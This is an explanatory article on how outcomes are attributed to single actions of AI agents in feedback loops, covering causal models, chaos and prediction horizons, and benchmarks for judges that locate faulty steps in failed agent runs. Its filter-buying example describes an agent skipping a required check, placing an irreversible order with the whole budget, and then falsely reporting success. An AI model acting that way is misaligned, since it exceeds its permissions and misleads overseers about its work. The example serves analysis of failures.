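# Attributing outcomes to single actions of AI agents in environments with feedback

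## Feedback, delay and what it means to attribute an outcome

An AI agent is a program that chooses actions and carries them out, often many in a row with little human approval. Companies use such agents, many of which run on large language models, to order stock, set prices, trade and manage equipment. When a result is bad, or surprisingly good, somebody has to work out what produced it. An attribution is a claim that a named action, agent or condition brought about an outcome, wholly or in part. Attribution is easy when an action has one quick effect and nothing reacts to it, but agents seldom work in such conditions. Their actions change prices, stock levels and loads, other agents and people respond, and the agents then act on situations they helped create.

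### Two agents in one shop

A shop sells one product. It pays $8 a unit and charges $10, and at that price customers buy 100 units a week. Every Monday an ordering agent orders as many units as the shop sold the week before, and the goods arrive two weeks later. A pricing agent cuts the price to $7 for any week that starts with more than 120 units in stock, and at $7 customers buy 150. One Monday the ordering agent mistakenly orders 200 units instead of 100.

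| Week | Ordered | Arrived | In stock | Price | Sold | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 100 | 100 | $10 | 100 | $200 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | $10 | 100 | $200 |
| 3 | 100 | 200 | 200 | $7 | 150 | −$150 |
| 4 | 150 | 100 | 150 | $7 | 150 | −$150 |
| 5 | 150 | 100 | 100 | $10 | 100 | $200 |
| 6 | 100 | 150 | 150 | $7 | 150 | −$150 |
| 7 | 150 | 150 | 150 | $7 | 150 | −$150 |
| 8 | 150 | 100 | 100 | $10 | 100 | $200 |

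The surplus arrives in week 3, the pricing agent discounts it, and the ordering agent treats the extra sales as demand and orders more. From then on, two discount weeks follow every normal one. By the end of the thirteen-week quarter, the shop has lost $200. It would have made $2,600 with an order of 100 in week 1.

The over-order was one of several causes of the loss. The price cuts made each unit sell below cost, the ordering rule turned the price cuts into new orders, and somebody connected the two agents without giving the ordering agent any way to tell a discount sale from a normal one.

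Much of the vocabulary used here comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) sets out the standard terms. The ordering agent's trajectory is the recorded sequence of its actions and what it observed after each. Its policy is the rule, fixed or learned, by which it chooses actions in each situation. Here the policy is to order the amount sold last week, with an occasional slip.

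In a feedback loop, an action changes the surroundings, and that change affects later actions. In their textbook on control engineering, Åström and Murray (2006) warn that simple cause-and-effect reasoning becomes circular in such systems because each part influences the other. Delay makes attribution even harder. The shop's running total first drops below zero in week 10, nine weeks after the slip, so an investigator who looks back a month finds only orders that follow the rule correctly.

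The sales column is misleading too. It looks like customer demand on a three-week cycle, although the number of customers willing to buy at each price never changed. Sterman (1987), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, found people making this mistake in the Beer Distribution Game, in which four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory, and each orders from the next. Customer orders rose once, from 4 cases a week to 8, and stayed there, but factory orders climbed to an average peak of 32. Sterman fitted an ordering rule to the 44 players and found that, on average, they accounted for only about a third of the goods they had ordered but not yet received. Asked afterwards to sketch customer demand, which only the retailers had seen, most players drew a wave, blaming customers for swings that their own orders had caused.

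Language-model agents produce the same swings. In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026), teams of identical agents amplified orders along the chain, though their orders varied far less than those of human players. In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026), Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues ran the game 30 times with GPT-5 mini in all four roles and the same customer demand each time. The average cost was 3,927 and the worst run cost 8,644. They also tracked the orders placed by another model, Qwen-3 4B. The differences between runs grew over the weeks and from the retailer up to the factory, because small early differences changed the stocks and backlogs on which later orders depended. These differences persisted when they held demand at 4 cases throughout, so changes in customer demand cannot explain them.

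### Working out what one action did

To trace an action's effect through a loop, an investigator needs some model of how the run unfolds. A structural causal model is a set of equations that give each variable's value from its direct causes and a chance term. For several agents acting step by step, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, write the state of the surroundings as

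S_t = g(S_{t−1}, A_{t−1}, U_t)

Here S_t is the state at step t (the shop's stock, goods on order and recent sales), A_{t−1} represents the agents' actions one step earlier, U_t represents chance events, and g is a fixed rule that combines them. Similar equations determine each action from the agent's information and a separate chance term, so the model can represent the slip in week 1. Because each variable is indexed by time and none depends on its own future, the feedback loop becomes a long chain that one can follow forward.

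An intervention sets one action or condition to a chosen value and lets everything after it unfold. Setting the first order to 100, while keeping the rules and the chance events the same, gives the profit of $2,600. That figure is a single-run counterfactual, meaning the result this run would have produced, with the same chance events, if one action had been different. With new chance events, the calculation would describe quarters of this kind in general rather than this one.

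"Had the action differed" is also vague until someone names the alternative. *The Probability of Causation* (2017) points out that a counterfactual question becomes precise only with a fully specified comparison. An attribution that gives a sum is therefore incomplete without its comparison. The over-order cost the shop $2,800 compared with an order of 100. Compared with an order of 150, which would have brought a discount every third week and a profit of $1,200, it cost $1,400. Compared with no order, it cost $2,000, because the empty week would also have recurred every three weeks.

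An effect can also be divided according to how it came about. If the ordering agent's later orders had all stayed at 100, the over-order would have caused two discount weeks and cost $700. The other $2,100 came about through the agent's own later orders. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) makes this kind of split in a simulated hospital case where a clinician and an AI assistant treat a patient with sepsis and the treatment fails. Had the clinician overridden the assistant at one step, the treatment would have succeeded with a likelihood of 82%. The paper attributes 45.6% of that effect to how the clinician and the assistant would have acted afterwards, and 54.4% to the change in the patient's condition. Even with a simulator, the split required assumptions about how chance enters the model. An investigator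 of a real ward or shop would also have to defend the model itself.

### Four questions about one loss

People who ask what caused the loss may be asking any of four things, and the shop gives a different answer to each.

Under the but-for test, an action caused an outcome if the outcome would not have occurred without it. The test concerns a single run. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020), a job discrimination case, the majority describes the test as changing one thing at a time to see whether the outcome changes. The over-order passes the test because the quarter would have ended in profit without it. The pricing agent's cut in week 3 also passes. If the agent had held the price for that week alone, the cycle would have begun a week later and the quarter would have closed with a $150 profit. The Court accepts that an outcome can have more than one but-for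 cause. For example, if one driver runs a red light and the other fails to signal, each may be a but-for cause of the crash.

The price cut passes only because the question was about a loss over thirteen weeks. Over a longer period, the one-week postponement would hardly have mattered. Dawid and Musio (2021), in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, stress how much depends on how one describes both the outcome and the action.

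To judge whether the over-order raised the chance of a loss, we have to consider many quarters. Suppose that in four quarters out of five the supplier ships a double delivery during the first three weeks. A double delivery starts the same cycle as an over-order, so the shop would lose money in 80% of quarters even without over-ordering. The over-order then raised the chance of a loss only from 80% to 100%.

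Dawid and Musio call this a question about the effects of causes, and they call the but-for question one about the causes of effects. The same distinction arises in court. More than three thousand women sued Pfizer, claiming that its drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. The court was willing to consider that an 80 mg dose could cause the disease, but held that the two women chosen as test cases had not shown that Lipitor caused theirs.

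Statistics about many cases can limit the range of probabilities that an action caused the outcome in one case, but they do not determine the exact probability. The risk ratio is the chance of the outcome with the action divided by the chance without it. If the cases are comparable and nothing about them influenced whether the action was taken, the probability that the action was a but-for cause is at least 1 − 1/(risk ratio). A ratio above 2 therefore puts that probability above one half, the usual standard in civil courts. Because the formula gives only a minimum, the probability can also exceed one half when the ratio is below 2.

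In the shop the ratio is 1.25, so the minimum is 20%. Here this is also the exact figure, so one in five of the quarters with both an over-order and a loss would have had no loss without the over-order. From these statistics alone, one would conclude that the over-order probably made no difference. But the delivery notes for this quarter list no double delivery, which raises the probability that the over-order made the difference from 20% to 100%.

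*Probabilities of causation of climate changes* (2017) distinguishes the probability of necessary causation from the probability of sufficient causation. The first is the chance that the outcome would not have occurred without the cause, given that both occurred. The second is the chance that introducing the cause would have produced the outcome, given that neither had occurred. Across all the shop's quarters, the over-order's probability of necessary causation is 20% and its probability of sufficient causation is 100%. An investigator cares mostly about necessity, while someone planning safeguards has good reason to look at sufficiency.

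Managers usually want to know instead whether a different policy would do better on average. Here the ordering rule is what needs fixing, even though the over-order caused this loss. Preventing the ordering agent's slips would still leave the shop with a loss in four quarters out of five. If the agent had based its orders on the last week without a discount, even the quarter with the over-order would have made $1,900, and no combination of one over-order and one double delivery would have produced a loss.

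The experiments by Long and colleagues also show that a policy can do well on average and still produce a very bad run. GPT-5 mini's costs were on average a third lower than those of student teams, but one run cost 8,644. Taking a majority vote over 10 or even 100 sampled answers for every order did not make the results more consistent. Limiting what each agent could spend lowered GPT-5 mini's costs by 25%, and further training of Qwen-3 4B lowered its average cost from 1,585 to 952 and its worst from 2,847 to 1,353. These results are good reasons to change a policy, but they do not identify which order ruined a particular run.

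Who should answer for the loss is a separate question, because it depends on duties, contracts and knowledge that no causal model contains. Triantafyllou and colleagues, in the 2022 paper, distinguish which actions were critical to an outcome from how responsible each agent is for it. They note that blame, in one influential account, also depends on what an agent believed its actions would lead to. The ordering agent made the slip, but it had no information about discounts, which the people who connected it to the pricing agent could have supplied. A reasonable reviewer might hold those people answerable even though they did nothing that quarter.

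### What stands in the way

The shop example is easy to analyze because its rules are known and its numbers are round. In practice, effects grow or fade at rates that nobody knows beforehand. The disturbance in the shop keeps its size indefinitely under one ordering rule and disappears after two weeks under another. In the runs of Long and colleagues, the differences grew, and in a chaotic system, differences too small to measure can eventually dominate the outcome. How far back to look therefore depends on the system, and a method that works for a fading effect may be useless for a growing one.

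Actions also interact, so their separate effects may not add up to the total. Removing the over-order would have restored the whole missing $2,800. Stopping every price cut would have done the same, apart from 100 unsold units in the storeroom. Together, the two effects come to $5,600, twice the actual shortfall. The opposite error occurs when either of two actions would have been enough to cause the outcome by itself, because the but-for test then attributes it to neither. Averages over many runs, such as the credit that learning algorithms assign to earlier actions, do not remove the problem. Pignatelli and colleagues add that late and noisy feedback makes it hard to tell lucky results from earned ones.

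Finally, as *Individual Causation with Biased Data* (2023) notes, neither the counterfactual events nor the "fact" of causation can ever be observed. More data of the same kind may not help. Suppose that half of all quarters end in a loss whether the agent orders 100 units or 200. Something outside the shop might decide the result, so that the order never matters. Or there might be two equally common kinds of quarter, one in which only the large order leads to a loss and one in which only the small order does, so that the order decides the result every time. Sales records of any length would look the same in both cases, and so would the results of a randomized experiment that recorded only orders and losses. To tell the cases apart, an investigator has to know something about how the losses come about.

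## How far ahead the effect of one action can be traced

### Effects that fade and effects that grow

Suppose an agent tries to keep a warehouse's stock at a target level, and x is the distance from that level. A simple model of the loop is

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + action + noise

At each step, the new deviation is the old one multiplied by a, plus the effects of the action and chance events. The number a reflects both the agent's surroundings and its routine corrections, so "action" here means anything the agent does beyond its routine. The effect of one such action is the difference between two runs that have the same chance events and are identical except for an extra push of one unit in one of them. Subtracting one run's equation from the other's cancels everything they share, leaving a difference that starts at 1 and is a^k after k steps. After ten steps, the difference is 0.11 if a = 0.8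 and 6.2 if a = 1.2.

Feedback can erase an action's effect or magnify it. Suppose a stock's deviation from its target grows by 20% a step when nobody reacts, and the agent removes 0.4 units for every unit of deviation. Each step then multiplies the deviation by a = 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8, so the agent's later corrections gradually erase the effect of its own mistake. If it removes 2.4 units instead, a becomes −1.2 and the stock swings above and below the target, further each time.

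An effect that fades can still do a lot of harm, because many losses add up over time. With a = 0.8, the push causes 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 5 units of deviation, 89% of it within the first ten steps. An investigator of this loop can safely ignore old actions. With a = 1.2, the effects of the oldest actions have had the most time to grow.

The effect is harder to see in the records than to calculate. If the noise has a standard deviation of one unit per step, ten steps of it produce a typical deviation of 1.7 units when a = 0.8 and 9.2 units when a = 1.2. Both are larger than the effect of the push. The growing loop magnifies every chance event along with the action, so even a large effect can still be hard to spot.

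Most real loops have many variables and do not respond in straight proportion. For these, engineers often rely on input-to-state stability, which *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of language models in control systems, expresses as

‖x(t)‖ ≤ β(‖x(0)‖, t) + γ(largest disturbance so far)

The term β shrinks towards zero over time, and γ increases with the size of the disturbance. If x(0) is the state that an action left behind, its contribution to the bound therefore fades. The survey treats the language model's errors as the disturbance, so bounded errors lead to bounded deviations. This guarantee is of little use if the errors can be very large, for example if nothing stops the agent from ordering a million units.

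### Chaos and the prediction horizon

Growth like that of the 1.2 loop has to stop eventually, because the warehouse fills up or the money runs out. Some systems stay within such limits and still magnify small differences. A system is chaotic if its state stays within bounds, never settles into a repeating cycle, and makes nearby runs separate exponentially. This can happen without any chance events. One example is the rule that replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x) at every step. Sequences that start from 0.3 and 0.3001 are still close after six steps, at 0.321 and 0.314, but after twelve steps they are at 0.55 and 0.15.

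The Lyapunov exponent λ measures how fast small differences grow. Two runs that start a small distance δ₀ apart are roughly δ₀·e^(λt) apart after time t. Formally, λ is the logarithm of the product of the factors by which successive steps stretch a small difference, divided by the number of steps, in the limit of an ever longer run. *On the difficulty of learning chaotic dynamics with RNNs* (Mikhaeil, Monfared and Durstewitz, 2021) gives this definition in terms of matrices. In the warehouse every factor is a, so λ = ln a, which is −0.22 for a = 0.8 and 0.18 for a = 1.2. The second loop has a positive exponent but is not chaotic, because nothing in its equation keeps x within bounds. For the rule 4x(1 − x), λ is ln 2, so small differences double at each step on average.

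The prediction horizon is the time after which small unknown differences make a system's exact course unpredictable. Suppose we know the state to within δ₀ and can tolerate an error of Δ. The forecast fails when δ₀·e^(λT) = Δ, and solving for T gives

T = (1/λ)·ln(Δ/δ₀)

With λ = 0.5 per hour, an initial error of 0.001 and a tolerance of 1, the horizon is 13.8 hours. Measuring the initial state ten times more accurately adds only 4.6 hours, and doubling the horizon requires measuring it a thousand times more accurately.

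The same limit applies to attribution. To estimate how a single run would have gone had the agent acted differently, an investigator calculates forward from the recorded state. Errors in that record grow during the calculation, and after 13.8 hours the result is no better than a guess. Because the limit depends on what the investigator does not know, a bigger action does not extend it. Unrecorded chance events shorten it. Replaying the run from an exact saved state removes the measurement error, but not the later chance events.

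The formula is only a first estimate. *Predictability*, a review of how physicists measure complexity, calls it too naive for realistic systems. The exponent is a long-run average, but growth varies during a run. It also describes the growth of infinitely small differences, so it may not hold for errors as large as the tolerance. *An extension of the Lyapunov analysis for the predictability problem* therefore lets the growth rate depend on the size of the error. Larger errors usually grow more slowly, which lengthens the horizon. If the rate in the example fell from 0.5 to 0.1 per hour once the error passed 0.1, the horizon would be 32 hours instead of 13.8. A smooth growth rate is of little use in systems with thresholds, such as a power grid where one overloaded line trips and overloads the next.

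### Why averages stay calm when single runs do not

A gradient is the change in a result per unit change in an action or setting, for very small changes. With chance events held fixed, it amounts to a single-run counterfactual for such a change. By the chain rule, the gradient of a late result with respect to an early action contains the product of the stretching factors of all the steps between them, the same product that defines λ. Mikhaeil and colleagues proved that the gradients of recurrent neural networks, which feed their own state back in at every step, stay bounded if the network settles into a stable state or cycle but grow without limit if it behaves chaotically.

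*Gradients are Not All You Need* (Metz, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) showed the effect in a simulated four-legged robot controlled by a neural network. With all randomness fixed, the robot's loss (a measure of how poorly it performed) changed smoothly with the network's settings over a few steps but became jagged over longer runs. Averaging over many random seeds made the loss much smoother, but the variance of the single-run gradients still grew exponentially with the length of the run.

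One of their examples, with numbers added, shows how both can be true. Suppose the loss at setting x is a shallow bowl with a fine ripple on it, (x/10)² + 0.1·sin(20x). The ripple's slope swings between −2 and 2, while at x = 5 the bowl's slope is only 0.1. Suppose also that chance shifts x by about 0.3 in each run, roughly the width of one ripple. Some runs land on a steep rise and others on a steep fall, so the ripple's slopes cancel and the average is the bowl's 0.1. But the slope from almost any single run is far from 0.1. Estimating the average slope from single-run slopes with a standard error of 0.01 takes about 20,000 runs. Comparing the average loss at x = 4.5 and x = 5.5 gives the same precision with about 120 runs at each setting. A finer ripple has steeper slopes, so the first method needs more runs, but the second is hardly affected. Metz and colleagues found the same advantage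 for methods that use only results, although these methods do worse when there are many settings to adjust.

*Forward and Adjoint Sensitivity Computation of Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (2012) notes that mathematicians have proved, for some classes of chaotic system, that long-run averages respond smoothly to small changes in a setting. That response is difficult to compute. In *Least Squares Shadowing sensitivity analysis of chaotic limit cycle oscillations*, Wang, Hu and Blonigan (2012) report that the usual calculation can overestimate the gradient by orders of magnitude. They instead compare the original run with a run of the altered system that stays close to it, rather than one that starts from the same point and drifts away. This method estimates how a permanent change of setting would affect the average, but not how one action affected one run.

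More recent tests show that how far ahead an effect can be traced depends heavily on the system. For *Same Physics, Different Gradients*, a survey of simulators that return gradients along with results, Shu, Huang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly launched a simulated chain of weights and springs at a wall, varying the launch speed by about one part in a million. When the chain bounced once and flew off, the spread of the gradients stayed flat. When a second wall behind the chain kept it bouncing, the spread grew about seventyfold between step 40 and step 1,300. They did not measure a Lyapunov exponent and do not call the chain chaotic.

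Gradients for the stiffness of each spring were also computed twice, once with numbers stored to about 16 digits and once to about 7. The results of the simulated runs differed by at most about two parts in ten thousand. The cosine of the angle between the two sets of gradients (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle) stayed close to 1 for the first 40 steps, but by step 320 it had fallen to 0.48, and on other hardware to 0.25. Rounding can therefore change which spring appears to have mattered most, even when it barely changes the outcome. An investigator who uses gradients to assign blame should repeat the calculation at higher precision before trusting it.

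### How sensitive language models are

A language model is also a feedback loop, because it writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and each token becomes part of the input for the next. In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) made changes near the limits of floating-point precision to the inputs of Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. Most changes had no effect, but a few caused sudden jumps in the model's internal state, so the median sensitivity was zero while the mean ran from hundreds of thousands to millions. The smallest changes vanished, rounding errors dominated the effect of somewhat larger ones, and for still larger ones the real difference in the input outweighed the rounding. Such jumps matter mainly when the top two tokens are almost tied. Around a tie that the researchers constructed, about 16% of neighboring test points had different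 top tokens.

*Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) traces such differences through whole answers from a small, 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model that always chose its top-ranked token. The researchers slightly disturbed the numerical form of the prompt and compared the answers. In about 90% of pairs, the texts were identical at first while the disturbance survived inside the model. Then one token differed, and the answers separated quickly. Because the separation comes in jumps, exponential curves fitted the data poorly, and the researchers concluded that discrete tokens prevent a robust global estimate of the largest Lyapunov exponent. The horizon formula therefore has no reliable λ here. The researchers instead counted the tokens before two answers first differ, which an investigator could also do for an agent.

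This count also depends on how much of the preceding text fits in the model's context window. With a medium-sized window, the disturbed prompt dropped out before any token had changed, so the answers never diverged. With a larger window, they diverged after a delay. An agent that keeps its whole history in context can therefore carry a small early difference for a long time.

When an agent uses tools, its environment also reacts to what it does. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran twelve configurations of coding agents ten times each on 500 software repair tasks, which produced 60,000 trajectories. Pairs of runs first differed within the first 1% of their tokens. This happened even at temperature 0, where a model should always pick its top-ranked token, because rounding and the way servers group requests still vary. In one pair, the first 93 tokens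 were the same, then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and put its patch in the wrong place, while the second searched a whole directory and solved the task.

The researchers attribute the opposite outcomes to that difference in wording. One pair of runs is weak evidence for this, because new random differences could enter at every later token. Early differences often don't change the result. One agent, Devstral-2 with a minimal set of tools, solved 63.5% of tasks on average and would solve an estimated 49.1% in all of five attempts. So for about half the tasks, the runs took different routes to the same success. Averages were steadier still, as in the robot simulation, with a configuration's success rate over all 500 tasks varying by only 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between its best and worst runs.

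Interaction between agents can magnify or damp a difference. Ye, Cao and colleagues (*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, 2026) had models play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. They wrote the same player personality in two formats and ran each version 30 times. When two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other, the change of format cut cooperation from 98.2% to 23.0%, a drop of 75.2 percentage points. Against opponents with fixed strategies, the same change shifted cooperation by an average of 27.1 points.

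| Model | Change in the format's effect when the opponent is another copy of the model |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | +48.1 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +46.2 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +28.7 points |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | −8.8 points |

The personality description stays in place for the whole game, so these figures measure the effect of a lasting condition rather than a single disturbance. Some of the increase may also come from having two affected players instead of one. *ValueFlow* (2026) comes closer to testing a single disturbance. It arranged agents in layers of five and disturbed the values of only the first layer. The disturbance travelled far and faded slowly for values on which individual agents were easily swayed, but later layers quickly corrected it where agents were hard to sway. A reviewer therefore cannot assume that a small error grew just because many agents were involved.

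### Comparing many runs with and without the action

Climate scientists face this problem with every heatwave. The weather is chaotic, and nobody can calculate what a particular summer would have been like without greenhouse gas emissions. They therefore simulate many summers with the emissions and many without, and count how often the event occurs in each collection, or ensemble. Let p₁ be its probability with the factor and p₀ its probability without. Hannart, Pearl and colleagues (2015), in *Causal counterfactual theory for the attribution of weather and climate-related events*, turn these two numbers into the probabilities of necessary and sufficient causation. The first formula is the one from the shop, since p₁/p₀ is the risk ratio:

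Necessity = 1 − p₀/p₁

Sufficiency = 1 − (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)

Suppose an agent's action raises the chance of an outage from 1% to 4%. Necessity is 1 − 0.01/0.04 = 0.75, and sufficiency is 1 − 0.96/0.99, or about 0.03. Comparing 1,000 pairs of runs shows why, if the two runs in each pair have the same chance events and differ only in the action.

| | Outage without the action | No outage without the action |
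|---|---|---|
| Outage with the action | 10 | 30 |
| No outage with the action | 0 | 960 |

Of the 40 outages that occur with the action, 30 would not have occurred without it, a proportion of 0.75. Of the 990 runs with no outage when the action is absent, adding it would cause an outage in 30, a proportion of 0.03.

Both formulas rest on two assumptions. One is exogeneity, which means that nothing that affected the outcome also influenced whether the factor was present. Climate modelers meet this condition by setting the emissions themselves. Agents usually violate it because they act in response to conditions that also affect the outcome. If an agent restarts servers mainly when they are already failing, restarts will look harmful in its logs. An investigator with a simulator can avoid this by setting the action in each run instead of letting the agent choose it.

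Monotonicity means that the factor never prevents the event, which is why the table has a zero. If the action could also prevent outages, the ten pairs with an outage either way might instead be ten outages that it prevented and ten others that it caused. All 40 outages with the action would then depend on it. Without monotonicity, 0.75 is only a minimum. *Probabilities of Causation* (2013) notes that frequency data alone cannot determine the exact figure.

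Hannart and colleagues argue that for many weather events, it would be physically unrealistic for emissions to make the event more likely overall but prevent it in some cases. This argument does not apply to a small action in a chaotic system, which can cause an outcome in some runs and prevent it in others. Suppose an outage occurs in 1% of runs whether or not an agent sends some trivial message, and enough time passes for the message to change the rest of the run unpredictably. The outcomes with and without the message are then practically unrelated. If an outage occurred, there is a 99% chance that it would not have occurred without the message, because outages are rare. The same is true of a rounding error or any other small event at that time. The ensemble formula gives 1 − 0.01/0.01 = 0 because the message made outages no more likely, and this is the useful number for a review that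 has to decide what to prevent.

As with the shop's loss, the result depends on how one defines the event. Hannart and colleagues defined the European heatwave of 2003 as a summer at least 1.6°C warmer than normal. They assumed that such a summer comes once in 1,250 years without human emissions and once in 125 years with them, which gives a necessity of 0.9 and a sufficiency of 0.0072. If the event is instead defined as at least one such summer in 200 years, both are about 0.8. This assumes that the yearly odds stay constant, which they admit is unrealistic. They chose the two return periods from wide ranges, 350 to 2,500 years without emissions and 100 to 1,000 years with them. Choosing 350 and 300 years would reduce necessity to 0.14, so the 0.9 is more useful as an illustration of the method than as a measure of the role of emissions.

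Estimating an action's effect on rare events requires large ensembles. Climate modelers typically have 10 to 100 runs of each kind. In the outage example, 100 runs without the action would contain no outages 37% of the time. The estimated necessity would then be 1 if the runs with the action contained at least one outage. With 10,000 runs of each kind, the 95% interval for the necessity narrows to roughly 0.69 to 0.80. That many runs may be feasible for a simple warehouse model, but rarely for a team of language-model agents. Adding runs also doesn't correct the error when a simulator reacts differently from the real system.

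## Finding the faulty step by reading the record

Most investigators have only the record of one failed run, without a simulator or thousands of other runs to compare. Engineers read the record by hand to identify the agent and the step that caused the failure, and many now give this job to a language model, which researchers call a judge. The judge receives the task and the trajectory and outputs an agent, a step number and a short reason.

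### Three meanings of "decisive"

Researchers use the term "decisive step" for the step blamed for a failure, but they define it differently. Suppose a company asks two agents to buy new filters for its ventilation units by Friday. A research agent finds out which filters fit, and a buying agent orders them. The units are model B.

| Step | Agent | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Research | Opens the request |
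| 2 | Research | Searches the equipment register and opens the first result, an old entry that lists model A |
| 3 | Research | Opens the maintenance log, which shows that model B replaced model A last year |
| 4 | Research | Concludes that the units are model A and tells the buying agent |
| 5 | Buying | Gets a quote for model A filters |
| 6 | Buying | Approves the quote and skips a required check against the log |
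| 7 | Buying | Spends the whole budget on an order that it cannot cancel |
| 8 | Buying | Reports that the right filters will arrive on Friday |

One definition picks the earliest step whose correction would reverse the failure. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines this formally. Suppose the action at step t is replaced with a feasible better one, everything before it stays the same, and the agents continue from there. If the new run succeeds, t is a decisive error, and the earliest such t is the root cause. In the example this is step 2, because if the research agent had opened the current entry, it would have found model B, and the skipped check at step 6 would have done no harm.

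This is the but-for test applied to each step in turn. It can single out an action that few people would call a mistake, such as opening the first search result. It also identifies no step when either of two errors would have caused the failure by itself, for example if the buying agent had also entered an old delivery address. Multiple errors are common. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, count more than one annotated error in 81% of the 143 runs in TRAIL, a collection of agent records, with an average of four per run.

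A second definition picks the earliest step after which every continuation fails. Here that is step 7, because until then the company could still have bought the right filters. "Every continuation" might mean everything a perfect agent could do, or only what this agent is likely to do. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses the second meaning and looks for the point after which the agent's own chance of success stays below 15%. If the buying agent hardly ever questions what it is told, that point comes at step 4.

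Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, also look for the point at which failure becomes inevitable, but take each agent's role into account. If an agent was supposed to catch an earlier error and missed it, they attribute the failure to the missed check. Under their rule, the faulty step is step 6.

The third definition picks the step that put the run on the wrong path, even if recovery was still possible. *SearchAuditor* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of it for agents that search the web. When a tool returns misleading information, the annotators blame the request if it was wrong, and otherwise the first step that misused the result. Under this rule, the decisive step is step 4, where the research agent ignored the log, because searching the register was sensible. The exact step is often debatable, so the annotators also mark a short span of acceptable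 steps.

Steps 2, 4, 6 and 7 are therefore all defensible answers, but choosing step 2 or 4 means blaming a different agent than choosing step 6 or 7. An investigator should choose the definition before reading the record, based on how the answer will be used. Someone deciding where to require human approval needs to identify step 7, while someone trying to improve the research agent's reasoning needs to identify step 4.

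### How often judges find the labeled step

Researchers test judges on failed runs in which the decisive step is already labeled. Who&When, published in 2025, started this line of work with 184 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The 126 runs from automatically generated systems average 9 steps, and the 58 from hand-crafted systems average 29. The best early method named the right agent in 53.5% of runs. Accuracy in finding the right step was much lower, at 25.5% on the shorter runs and 8.8% on the longer ones.

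TraceElephant, a benchmark by Chen and colleagues, has 220 failed runs with much fuller records. Their best method that worked from the record alone let a model search it and look up details as needed. It found the right agent in 65.9% of runs and the right step in 30.3%. Simpler methods found the right step less often. Giving the model the whole record at once worked in 28.1% of runs, showing it one more step at a time in 16.7%, and having it repeatedly choose which half contained the error in 12.9%. In all these tests, the model also had the correct answer to the task. Without that answer, which is closer to the position of an investigator who knows only that the result was bad, the best method's step accuracy fell to 26.1%.

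Labeling natural failures takes experts a long time, and they often disagree. Before discussing their differences, the TraceElephant annotators had an agreement score of 0.72 on which agent was at fault and 0.64 on which step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. *Who&When Pro* (2026) avoids this problem by creating failures deliberately. Its pipeline exactly replays the beginning of a successful run, inserts an error at a chosen step and lets the run continue to failure, so the label is known in advance. It produced 12,326 failed runs from 26 benchmarks, covering three modalities, including text and video.

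The table shows how often recent methods identify the labeled step. The middle column gives the best result from prompting alone with a general-purpose model. In that column, the Who&When figures come from *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), and the others come from Jin and colleagues. ReCast, in the last column, is a specialized system that learns from labeled runs. It uses a language model's internal numerical states as the model processes the record.

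| Runs | Prompted model | ReCast |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, automatically generated | 52.4% (GPT-5.6 Terra) | 45.4% |
| Who&When, hand-crafted | 39.3% (Claude Opus 4.8) | 33.3% |
| TraceElephant, Captain-Agent system | 29.4% (GPT-5.6 Luna) | 35.7% |
| TraceElephant, Magentic-One system | 18.9% (Qwen3.5-27B) | 27.0% |
| Who&When Pro, text runs | 63.6% (GPT-5.6 Luna) | 91.4% |

The two columns are not directly comparable on Who&When, because Zheng and colleagues appear to have used only about half of the runs. Their percentages are consistent with test sets of 63 and 28 runs, so one run would change the hand-crafted score by 3.6 points. The faulty agent is still easier to identify than the faulty step, and Claude Opus 5 identified the right agent in 82% of the hand-crafted runs.

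### High scores without reading

A judge can score well without understanding the runs if the labels follow a pattern. Naagarajan and Streif found such a pattern in failed runs of customer-service agents for an airline and a shop. Most of these agents gave up and handed the customer to a human while the task was still possible, so no step made success unreachable. By convention, the label for these runs marks the point where the agent gave up, which is usually the end. On three sets of runs with mostly such failures, a rule that always names the last step is right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time.

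Only 66 of the 596 failures (11.1%) had a verified decisive step, meaning one that put the goal out of reach. On those 66, the last-step rule does hardly better than chance. The share of failures with a decisive step ranges from none for one agent on the airline tasks to 87% for another on telephone-support tasks, so an investigator cannot assume that a failure has one.

Some low scores depend as much on how the decisive step is defined as on the judge's skill. One judge, Mistral-Small-24B, agreed with the labels on 41% of a small airline agent's failures. After being told that giving up counted as the decisive step, it agreed on 85%.

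Naagarajan and Streif propose subtracting what position alone can achieve:

Lift = judge's accuracy − accuracy of the best position-only rule

On Who&When, the best rules that don't use the record's content score 16% on the automatically generated runs, by always naming the first step, and 12% on the hand-crafted ones, by always naming the last. The original score of 8.8% on hand-crafted runs was worse than always naming the last step. The recent scores of 52.4% and 39.3% are far above these baselines, so today's judges get useful information from the text.

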